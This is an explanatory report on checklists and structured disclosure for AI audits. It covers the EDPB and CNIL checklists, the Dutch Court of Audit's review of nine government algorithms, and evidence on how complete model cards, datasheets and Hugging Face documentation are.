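# Checklists for AI system audits: what they cover and whether structured disclosure improves evaluations

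## What an AI audit is and what a checklist is meant to do

An AI audit is a formal examination of an AI system, or of claims about it, against stated criteria. Developers audit their own products, buyers audit what they are about to buy, and lawmakers have begun to call for outside auditors. Much of this work uses standard forms. A checklist is a fixed list of questions that someone answers with yes, no or not applicable, usually with a reason. Structured disclosure means that a developer publishes information, or hands it over, in a fixed format that covers the same questions in every report. The best-known example is the model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. The longer document that a developer publishes with a new model is called a model report or system card. The people who design these forms usually hope to improve the testing itself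 as well as the paperwork.

### Audits and evaluations

Suppose a tool screens job applications by scoring each CV from 0 to 100, and a recruiter interviews the people with the highest scores. An evaluation is a test or study of how the tool behaves. It might involve running 1,000 old applications through the tool and checking how often its choices match those of experienced recruiters, and whether it picks women as often as men. An audit examines whether the tool meets a set criterion, such as that the selection rates for women and men must be within five percentage points of each other. The auditor may rely on the vendor's evaluation or run a new one, and may also look at things that no test of the tool can reveal, such as who at the employer can override a score. A checklist might include the question "Did you test on applications that the tool had not seen in training?" Structured disclosure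 would have every vendor publish the number of test applications, the selection rates by sex, the date and the version in the same format.

Usage in the field is less consistent than this. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that people often treat auditing, evaluation and assurance as the same thing. According to *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), international standards reserve "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, so a standards body probably wouldn't call a test of the CV tool an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" to cover both evaluation, which measures or analyses a system, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true.

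*Audit Cards* (2025) probably draws the most useful distinction, between designing a test, running it and publishing the results. A checklist most directly affects the publishing. It can improve reporting quality (how completely and clearly a report describes what the testers did and found) without affecting evaluation quality (how well they designed and ran the test).

### Who fills in the form and who reads it

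*Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a first-party audit as a company's examination of its own product, a second-party audit as one done by a customer or someone the customer hires, and a third-party audit as one done by an ostensibly independent body. It also notes that some people would count a consultant paid by the vendor as a third party, while others would deny that such a consultant provides external oversight.

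Who fills in the checklist matters a good deal. The vendor of the CV tool knows its own test best but has a strong incentive to present it favourably. An outside auditor has less incentive to do so but may see only what the vendor chooses to show. A researcher who scores published reports a year later sees even less. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of co-host Humane Intelligence, said that, as standard practice, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Some checklists are meant for more than one group. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists the self-assessment checklist of the European Commission's expert group as a tool for both developers and independent auditors.

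Readers also want different things. A regulator wants to know whether the CV tool meets a rule, an employer whether it will work on that employer's applicants, a peer reviewer whether the numbers support the claim, and a rejected applicant whether the tool was fair. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) review 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They distinguish producers of documents from consumers and describe a problem with incentives, since the people who write the documents are often not the ones who benefit from them.

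A single form can be used for conflicting purposes. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. Some of the officials they interviewed wanted evidence about training data and risk. Several vendors wanted to use the form to market their products, and one city finance specialist did not care how the AI worked so long as it solved the problem.

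### How a form could improve an evaluation

A checklist helps most directly by reminding developers to do something in time. The question about unseen applications helps only if the CV tool's developers read it before training, when they can still set some applications aside. If they first read it a week before launch, they may have to answer "no", and fixing the problem may be expensive. Pilots and surgeons use checklists mostly as reminders like this. Structural engineers use them to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, think this is the better model for AI ethics, where people dispute the concepts and no agreed list of fixes exists. A form completed afterwards loses most of the benefit of a reminder. Developers forget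 what they did, and Winecoff and Bogen report that reconstructing it later is slow and error-prone.

A form can also make omissions visible. A thirty-page report on the CV tool might never mention women, and readers would notice only if they thought to look. An empty box is easier to notice and to count. Kuehnert and colleagues found that 21 of 39 completed FactSheets gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number.

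The third route is comparison. If every vendor records the test data, the scoring rule and the version in the same way, a buyer can compare two tools and another team can rerun the test. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes such a record under five headings (context, scope, structure, method and alignment) and fills it in for three well-known AI tests. This shows that the form can describe quite different evaluations, but not that people will use it to compare or rerun them. The format may also help readers, since studies reviewed in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found that people extract information faster from cards than from running text. But a good format doesn't help if the answers are uninformative. One FactSheet offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which nobody outside the company can compare with anything.

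### How a form could fail

A common worry is that checklists encourage box-ticking. Most of the AI ethics checklists that Madaio and colleagues surveyed ask yes-or-no questions, which in their view turns hard decisions into "a deceptively simple compliance process". Similar problems arose in aviation, where airline crews missed critical actions because they skipped items, or bundled several into one, when they thought another check already covered them. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the problem went beyond the checklist itself, and that an airline's procedures and culture determined whether it worked. Winecoff and Bogen report that some AI teams, under time pressure, paste in answers from documents that describe a different system.

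Checklist answers can also be false without anyone checking them. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, compared the records at their institution with what observers saw in the operating theatre. The records showed 100% compliance with the surgical checklist, but the observers found 3.5%. The study covers surgery at one institution, but a similar gap could arise in AI because some disclosures get little checking. For example, the GovAI Coalition, which runs the FactSheet, reviews submissions mainly for completeness and leaves accuracy to each government.

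A form might also move effort from testing to paperwork. A team with 40 hours for the CV tool that spends 15 on the form has 25 left for the test. There is little evidence that this happens, and the studies in Winecoff and Bogen's review mostly describe the opposite problem, in which busy teams neglect documentation because their employers reward shipping products. They also report that organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it, so if forms do take time from testing, it is probably where they are compulsory.

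Finally, the questions may not fit the system. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues observe that general-purpose checklists can lack the relevance or specificity people need to use them. A box for "accuracy" suits a tool that reads postcodes, but for the CV tool it is unclear what a correct answer would be. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the models and the software around them. A form with no box for the version can therefore become out of date without anyone noticing. Bogen wants auditors to disclose the version, along with their methods and assumptions.

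### From a filled-in box to a better decision

Between a completed form and any benefit to the world lie four links, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | For the CV-screening tool | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The item is reported | The form gives a result: 92% agreement with recruiters on 1,000 unseen applications | Reading the form |
| The report is true | The test took place, and none of the 1,000 applications came from the training data | Inspecting data and logs, or repeating the test |
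| The evaluation was sound | Agreement with recruiters is a good sign of who will do the job well | Comparing scores with later job performance |
| Someone decides better because of it | An employer passes over a worse tool and hires better people | Comparing employers who had the form with employers who did not |

Evidence that one link holds doesn't show that the next one does. If each link held in 80% of the cases where the previous one held, all four would hold in about 41% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A study of the top row alone would find an encouraging 80%.

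Medicine has debated the difference between good reporting and sound research for longer than AI has. *Cars, CONSORT 2010, and Clinical Practice*, a commentary on the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials, sorts studies by whether the report is clear and whether the trial was good. A clear report of a flawed trial is still useful because readers can see the flaw, but with a poor report they can't tell whether the trial was good. The best argument for reporting forms is therefore the modest one that they help readers tell good studies from bad, without improving the bad ones.

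The last link is the hardest to show, and Winecoff and Bogen found little evidence that ties documentation directly to better governance. In one experiment they review, practitioners who had documentation about a dataset raised ethical concerns without prompting more often than those who had none. Those without it often raised similar concerns once a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to turn concerns into concrete plans. A break in one link doesn't always stop the later ones, though. A vague answer on a FactSheet breaks the reporting link but can still prompt a buyer to ask the right question, and Kuehnert and colleagues think the form may be best at starting such conversations.

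### Reliability, comparability and validity

Whether an evaluation is sound depends on several questions that measurement theory has names for. One is reliability, which is whether repeating the evaluation, or having another team do it, gives about the same result. If the CV tool judges the same 200 applications twice and gives the same verdict on 190, the agreement is 95%. That figure can overstate reliability, because a tool that rejected 90% of applications at random would agree with itself 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible. If the CV tool also rejects 90% of applications, its kappa is (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.72.

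Two results are comparable if testers obtained them in similar enough ways. For example, vendor A reports 92% accuracy and vendor B reports 85%, but 90% of the applicants in A's test pool were unqualified, compared with half of those in B's. A tool that rejected everyone would have scored 90% on A's pool and 50% on B's. A's tool beats that baseline by 2 points and B's by 35. A comparison can also mislead if testers use different benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) or different elicitation (the prompting, tools and settings used to draw out a model's best performance).

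Validity is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose the CV tool matches recruiters' past choices 92% of the time, and a year later half the people hired through it are doing well, the same share as among people hired without it. The 92% measured how well the tool imitates recruiters, not how well it picks good employees. Random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025), so a test can be very consistent and still wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that an AI judge marking customer-service conversations as pass or fail repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, only 56.2% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

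*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review in which slightly under half of the benchmarks came with no argument or evidence that they measure what they claim to measure. Benchmarks also cover risks unevenly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions in which 61.6% of the coverage relevant to EU regulation concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight.

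### Strong and weak evidence that a form works

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of whether a form improves evaluations. For example, 200 teams about to evaluate a CV tool could be randomly split in half, with only one half given the form. Judges who don't know which teams had the form would then assess the evaluations. Apart from chance, only the form could explain a difference between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but are poor measures of the real question. A trial that counted completed boxes would test only whether the form changes what teams report, not whether it improves their evaluations.

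A before-and-after comparison that accounts for the earlier trend comes next. Suppose the share of reports that describe a test on unseen data is 40%, 45% and 50% in the three years before a form is introduced, and 55% and 60% in the two years after. The share rises by five points a year throughout. Comparing only the averages, 45% before and 57.5% after, would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the form.

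Scoring a set of reports once gives weak evidence of a form's effect, however careful the scoring. The FactSheet count, for example, shows what 39 vendors disclosed but not what they would have disclosed without the form. Interviews can show why a form fails but not how often. The weakest evidence is a demonstration in which a form's designers fill it in themselves, which is common. Only eight of the 37 frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed came with any empirical evidence about their use.

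Surgical safety checklists show why the ranking matters in practice. Early observational studies reported large falls in deaths and complications, and hospitals around the world adopted the checklists. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and Saskin, 2014) then compared more than 100,000 operations before adoption with a similar number after it, across 101 hospitals. The adjusted risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. The study compared three-month periods, so it provides little evidence about longer trends, and its results are consistent with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The figures also don't show whether the checklist did not work or whether staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks, as at Brown's institution.

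## Audit checklists used by European public bodies

The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It commissioned an outside expert, Gemma Galdon Clavell, to write a checklist for inspecting AI systems. She submitted it in January 2023, and the Board published it in June 2024 with a note at the front that the views are the author's and not the Board's official position. *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) takes the auditor through six steps, from a first description of the system to a public report. The method suits systems that make decisions about people from known data. Its examples include hiring, so it fits the CV-screening tool well.

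### The six steps

The audit begins with a model card, which gives the auditor a first picture of the system. The card is a list of headings to fill in, most of which cite a GDPR article. "System name/code and version" cites Article 5.2, which requires organisations to show that they comply with the law. The vendor of the CV tool could fill it in from a release log. "Impact rates per category and profile" cites Article 5.1.d, the accuracy principle. For this entry, the vendor would need to give the share of women and of men that the tool selected, with the date and the version that produced the figures.

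Alongside the card, the inspector fills in a table of eight kinds of document, including data-sharing agreements, ethics approvals, transparency reports and the data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing starts. The inspector marks each document as available, not available or not applicable. An available document needs a link or details such as author and date, and a missing one needs a justification. The CV vendor might link its impact assessment, explain that it has no transparency report because no client has asked for one, and mark academic papers as not applicable. The table records only whether a document exists, so a careless impact assessment would count as available just as a thorough one would.

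The next step is the system map, which shows the model within the wider system and the process it is used in. For the CV tool, the model is the formula that produces the score. The system also includes the upload page and the ranked list that recruiters see, and the process runs from the job advert to the decision to hire. The auditor can draft the map from the model card, and the developers then correct and complete it. This step also has a long list of questions for data protection authorities. One is, "Are levels or thresholds defined for interpreting and using the inference results?" It cites Article 24.1, which requires whoever controls the data to take suitable measures to comply and be able to prove it. A written cut-off score, with records showing that recruiters kept to it, would answer the question.

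The third step is to identify the moments at which bias can enter. Galdon Clavell describes a loop with eight of them, from the world to the data, through the sample, the variables and the predictions, to decisions that change the world again. The CV tool could pick up historical bias by learning from recruiters who preferred men. Automation bias could enter much later, if recruiters stop reading the CVs of people with low scores. One question in this step is "Has the sample size been verified as adequate?", which falls under Article 5.1, on the basic principles for handling personal data. Another, under Article 5.1.d, is whether the system treats people differently when they differ in sensitive characteristics. The vendor could answer it by running the same CVs twice with only the sex and first name changed. This reading of Article 5.1.d is a little generous, since the article requires organisations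 to keep accurate data about people, and Galdon Clavell extends it to the accuracy and consistency of a model's predictions.

Bias testing, the fourth step, has no list of questions and cites no articles. Because an inspector may not have time to examine every source of bias, Galdon Clavell sets a minimum of defining the protected groups, testing the system's output, examining the training data and calculating fairness metrics. The auditor chooses the metrics, with the difference and the ratio between two groups' rates as suggested starting points, and there is no pass mark.

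The freedom to choose a metric can change the result. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and 120 of the men and 150 of the women are qualified. The CV tool shortlists 120 men and 90 women, all of them qualified. An auditor who follows the checklist and compares shortlisting rates finds no problem, because the rate is 30% for both sexes. An auditor who also follows the checklist but compares the chances of qualified applicants finds that the tool picked every qualified man and only 60% of the qualified women. Galdon Clavell hopes that audits will let buyers compare systems and vendors, but that would be hard if each auditor picked a different metric.

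The adversarial audit is optional, although Galdon Clavell highly recommends it for high-risk systems once they are in use. The auditor collects evidence about the system's effects without relying on the developer, for example by scraping websites, interviewing users or creating fake profiles. For the CV tool, an auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. This step also lacks questions and article references. Leaving it optional is odd, because it is the most direct check on whether the earlier answers are complete and true.

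The last step is to write three kinds of report. An internal report lists the problems and the fixes, and need not be public. A public report describes the system, the method and the improvements, and proposes when and how to repeat the audit. Periodic reports follow. Galdon Clavell notes that algorithmic auditors, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions and monitor whether the developer carries them out. This probably gets more problems fixed, but the same auditors may judge their own advice at the next audit.

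### Good and empty answers

The CV vendor could answer the question about thresholds like this: "Recruiters read every CV that scores 60 or more. We chose 60 in March by running version 2.3 on 1,000 past applications, and 91 of the 100 people whom recruiters had interviewed scored at least 60. The test file and the log of overrides are attached." An auditor can rerun the test, look for recruiters who ignore the cut-off, and ask about the nine people who fell below it.

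When asked whether the sample size is adequate, the same vendor might write, "Yes, our data science team has verified the sample." That answers the question as worded but leaves out how many women were in the sample and what number the team would have considered too few. If 40 of the 1,000 past applicants were women, the vendor can say very little about how the tool treats women, and the auditor would learn this only by asking for the data.

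Many of the questions have this weakness because they ask whether a procedure, a definition or a document exists. Galdon Clavell partly guards against it by telling inspectors to look for evidence on each point. How well that works depends on the inspector's time and skill. The document reports no trial of the checklist on a real system.

Galdon Clavell also acknowledges that an audit examines a system that already exists, so it does not prompt anyone to ask "whether a system should exist in the first place". More evidence would not remove this limit. The inspector comes close to that question under Article 35.7.b, on necessity and proportionality, by asking whether anyone compared the AI with other options, with people's rights in mind. The vendor could truthfully answer yes even if a short written test would have served the employer better.

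### When the developer fills in the form

In January 2026 the French data protection authority, the CNIL, published *Development of AI Systems*, a checklist for people who build AI systems. Its 11 sheets cover whether the GDPR applies, the legal basis for processing data, data reuse, retention periods, people's rights, annotation, security and impact assessment. They do not cover duties under the EU's AI Act.

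Most entries in the CNIL's list are instructions, such as "Conduct a test run with fictitious, synthetic, or anonymized data." A developer using it can still choose to record an age range instead of a date of birth, whereas an inspector using Galdon Clavell's checklist asks afterwards whether the vendor justified its data. The CNIL also tells developers to skip websites that object to scraping, and to attack their own model to see whether personal data can be extracted from it. An auditor who arrives two years later would struggle to reconstruct these steps and could only check whether someone kept records of them.

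The timing also brings the developer closer to the question that can't come up in Galdon Clavell's audit. Before building anything, the developer should check that less intrusive methods cannot achieve the same result and, if necessary, document why the project needs machine learning. But this comparison is mainly about privacy, so the CV vendor would not have to ask whether ranking applicants by score is a good way to hire.

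The French list is also easier to complete badly because its sheets have no column for evidence or reasons, although several entries include instructions for the developer to document a choice. A team could skip a line without anyone outside noticing. The list also covers bias much less, mainly in the last sheet, as a risk to include in the impact assessment. The CV vendor could therefore complete the other ten sheets without comparing results for women and men.

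### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and performance, has used a checklist on systems in daily operation. It set out its framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). According to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, other Dutch audit organisations had been eager to start auditing algorithms but had no good method.

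The framework has 63 questions: 8 on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy and 16 on IT management. Ethics is a fifth theme, covered within the other four. Each question is listed with the risk it addresses. For the risk of unauthorised access, for example, the auditor checks whether access rights change as soon as an employee leaves or moves to another job. Before starting, the auditor answers seven general questions, such as whether the algorithm uses personal data, to decide which of the 63 are relevant.

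The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report on its first audit with the framework, explains how the answers become a verdict:

1. The auditors rate each control (a measure meant to limit a risk) as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using documents, interviews and what they observe during those interviews.
2. They rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means high risk by default, but the auditors can lower the rating if the context or other measures justify it.
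3. They decide whether the algorithm meets the framework. It does not if the remaining risk is high on one or more of the important elements.

The Court chose nine algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed most likely to have problems. Three met the basic requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the framework? | Main problems |
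|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Yes | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to the right address | Yes | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Yes | |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses applications for COVID-19 business support | No | IT management |
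| Benefits department of the tax authority | Assesses applications for housing benefit | No | IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | No | IT management |
| Police | Predicts where and when the risk of crime is high | No | No check for bias, no privacy impact assessment, more data collected than needed |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourced without clear agreements on responsibilities |
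| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Outsourced without clear agreements, no privacy impact assessment |

Three of the nine systems passed, but the Court warns against generalizing from this result to the whole government because it deliberately chose risky cases. All three were technically simple, such as a decision tree or a program that matches records. Four other simple systems failed.

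The most common failure was a kind of IT weakness, not specific to AI, that the Court had been reporting across the government for years. None of the six organisations that failed could tell whether only the right staff could access or change the algorithm and its data. The passport-photo check had a less familiar problem, which was that the identity office had outsourced it and did not know which features of a photo the software used. The office had no way to find out whether the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often.

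The audit also found weak evaluations. Most of the organisations did not check for bias. In large-scale processing, many treated the absence of error messages as proof that everything worked. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency used experience from earlier rounds to improve its model, but it never analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received, so nobody could tell whether the algorithm was approving and rejecting the right applications.

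However, the Court mostly judged controls and did not measure outcomes itself. It reported that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms, which is different from finding bias. A pass means that an organisation had taken measures against the known risks, but it doesn't show, for instance, the error rate of the driving-fitness system. The framework covers whether an organisation evaluates its algorithm properly, so a pass is indirect evidence of a sound evaluation and can't replace one.

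### What happened after the audits

The state secretary for digitalisation asked technology and privacy officers in the departments whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed them. The officers judged that the risks were under sufficient control for the time being. Several of the audited organisations rejected some or all of the conclusions of the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022), and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying. The identity office accepted the findings on its controls, with a reservation. In its reply, which the Court published, the office added that it had already dealt with the point about checking its supplier, that nobody had complained about the algorithm, and that switching it off could leave people with photos that cause trouble at borders. The absence of complaints is weak evidence,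 since someone whose photo was rejected could not know that the software was at fault.

The Court has audited algorithms every year since. Szabó's (2025) letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, reported that the Court was examining three algorithms for its annual audit, as in previous years. That is few compared with the number the government uses. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* surveyed 70 government organisations in 2024 and found 433 AI systems, about half without a proper risk assessment (DutchNews.nl, 2024).

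In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work for the Court, quote a colleague who says that privacy has become a higher priority and that organisations made "significant leaps in their data processing documentation after these audits". They also call the audits a wake-up call for organisations with shortcomings. These effects are plausible, but the auditors are reporting on their own work, and they give no counts or comparison with organisations that the Court did not audit. New EU rules and a national scandal over childcare benefits were also pushing Dutch agencies to make such changes. The only concrete improvement the colleague mentions is in documentation, which may or may not have led to better testing. One organisation was trying to finish more than fifty impact assessments with a small team,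 and hurried assessments may add little beyond paperwork.

### Whether two auditors would agree

A checklist is supposed to give the same result for a system no matter who inspects it. At the Dutch Court, at least two people assessed each algorithm, the whole team then discussed all nine, and the auditors checked their judgements for consistency. But the Court does not report how often the assessors agreed before the discussion. Discussion can correct mistakes, and it can also let the most confident person decide, so a joint verdict is not evidence that two separate teams would have reached the same one.

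Agreement between auditors matters a great deal when a single high risk is enough to fail an algorithm. The Court's summary chart covers 12 important elements. If an auditor wrongly rated each element as high risk 5% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, an algorithm with no serious weakness would fail about 46% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). Two auditors who agreed on 11 of the 12 elements could still reach opposite verdicts. The chart doesn't help readers spot close cases, because it puts medium and high risk in one category.

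As a safeguard, the Court sends its draft findings to each organisation, which can then supply more documents. In its draft report, the Court stated that the identity office had no public privacy policy, but it removed the passage after the office showed that it had one. The process worked as intended, and the correction also shows that a finding can depend on which documents an organisation first supplied.

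Auditors would probably disagree most about when context justifies lowering a risk rating, for which the Court gives no fixed rule. Some discretion is hard to avoid. A member of Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen's team says that no two algorithms are the same and that the framework may need adjusting for each. Adjustments make the questions fit better, but they also make verdicts harder to compare from year to year. The Dutch framework at least has fixed ratings and a stated rule for failing. Auditors using Galdon Clavell's checklist would have more room to differ, because they choose the fairness metrics and decide what counts as a pass.

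A direct test of whether audit teams agree would be fairly cheap. Two teams could receive the same documents, hold separate interviews and rate the same 63 controls without conferring. If both teams rated 70% of controls effective, 20% partly effective and 10% ineffective, and they agreed on 50 of the 63 controls (79%), kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would be only about 0.55, which is moderate agreement for a procedure that auditors can use to judge a government system unfit.

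## Model cards: the developer's own form

Galdon Clavell's audit starts from a model card, and the developer supplies most of its contents. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with every trained model, showing how well the model works for different groups of people. At the time, developers mainly compared models by their performance on a whole test set, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). An average can hide a group for whom the model fails, and often nobody noticed until people in that group complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition software could not detect her face. She and colleagues later showed that such systems made disproportionately many mistakes on darker-skinned women.

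### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues filled in an example card for a program that detects smiles in photos.

| Section | What the developer records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photos; not for judging emotions |
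| Factors | What might change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting, and which of these the card covers | Covers gender and age, but not race, skin type, camera or lighting |
| Metrics | Measures, reasons for choosing them, cut-off scores, uncertainty | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test data, why the developer chose it, how they prepared it | The test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
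| Training data | The same, or at least the mix of groups | The training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | When the program detected a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested | An ideal test set would include skin type, camera and lighting |

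The card differs most from earlier documentation by reporting results for combinations of groups. In 1976 a US court rejected a claim that General Motors discriminated against Black women, because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. The same problem could go unnoticed in the CV-screening tool. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and the tool shortlists 20, 40, 40 and 20 of them. The shortlisting rate is 30% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants. A card with only those four figures would show no disparity, although a white woman is twice as likely as a Black woman to be shortlisted.

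The developer picks the groups and metrics for a model card and can keep proprietary training data mostly private. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and also recommended outside audits.

Mitchell and colleagues' second example covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. They suggest that writing a card at every launch might help a team find such problems earlier. That is plausible, but some users had already reported this problem. The example therefore shows that a card can display a known bias, but not that writing one would have revealed it.

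### Datasheets for the data

A model card has little room for the data behind the model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a companion form for datasets. The idea comes from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. One of the paper's examples is Amazon's automated hiring system, which the company cancelled because it amplified gender bias.

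A datasheet's questions follow the stages of a dataset's life cycle: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded them to discourage yes-or-no answers and say they are not a checklist. The CV vendor could answer Galdon Clavell's question on sample size with just a yes. A datasheet asks how many records there are, which subpopulations the data identifies and how many records belong to each, so the vendor would have to write that 40 of the 1,000 past applicants were women.

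Datasheets are meant to help the people who build a dataset, who should read all the questions before they collect anything, and the people who use it later, who can judge whether it suits their purpose. Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, since automation would remove the reflection that writing one is meant to prompt. They also warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

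"Datasheets for Datasets" includes completed datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of faces and one for studying whether a text is positive or negative. These were chosen largely because their creators had documented them well, which made the answers easy to find. The examples therefore show what a good datasheet looks like, but give little idea of how the form works for a badly documented dataset, where it would matter more.

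### What developers fill in on Hugging Face

Model cards became common through Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, trace this to Mitchell's move there from Google. Hugging Face made the card a text file stored with the model, beginning with a block of machine-readable data. Its template has sections for bias, risks and limitations, but developers may leave them blank. Google and Salesforce also publish cards for their public models, according to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024).

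*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of what developers write in model cards, but it is now dated. It covers Hugging Face as of October 2022, when the site held 74,970 models. By February 2026 the site held about 2.7 million, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 only 32,111 models (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A keyword search found a section on training in about 74% of the cards, on limitations in 17% and on evaluation in 15%. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

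Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic and found results in only 27% of the sections, which is about 4% of all cards (0.154 × 0.269). The true figure may be higher, because sorting by topic can miss some results. The results they found mostly covered a whole test set at once, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to change.

A newer study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found much fuller cards. It rated 11 categories in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, often superficially, and over 80% had nothing on interpretability (how well people can understand why the model gives an answer). Mamirov and colleagues write that coverage of safety-critical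 categories often falls below 50%, but in the figures they give, only interpretability is below that level.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licence. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) used a free tool to generate these records for the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, then scored how complete they were. The average record was 54% complete overall, but the part that corresponds to a model card was only 19.5% complete. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

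The studies give very different answers to a simple question, which is how many cards report on evaluation.

| Study | Sample | How the researchers scored it | Share that covers evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keyword search for an evaluation section | 15.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Metrics mentioned or described in detail | Over 90% |
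| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 generated records, 2026 | Metrics field filled in by the tool | 0% |

The zero almost certainly comes from a limitation of the tool, which also found no statement of intended use in any of the 97,940 records, although many cards have one. The 19.5% therefore measures what the software could extract and probably understates what the cards contain. The gap between 15% and 90% is harder to explain. Documentation may have improved, but Mamirov and colleagues counted any mention of metrics, and their 100 cards may have come from better-known models, so these figures can't show a trend.

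Model cards are hard for software to process, partly because they share so little structure. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage. Databases of test scores, such as Evaluation Cards, are one attempt to work around this.

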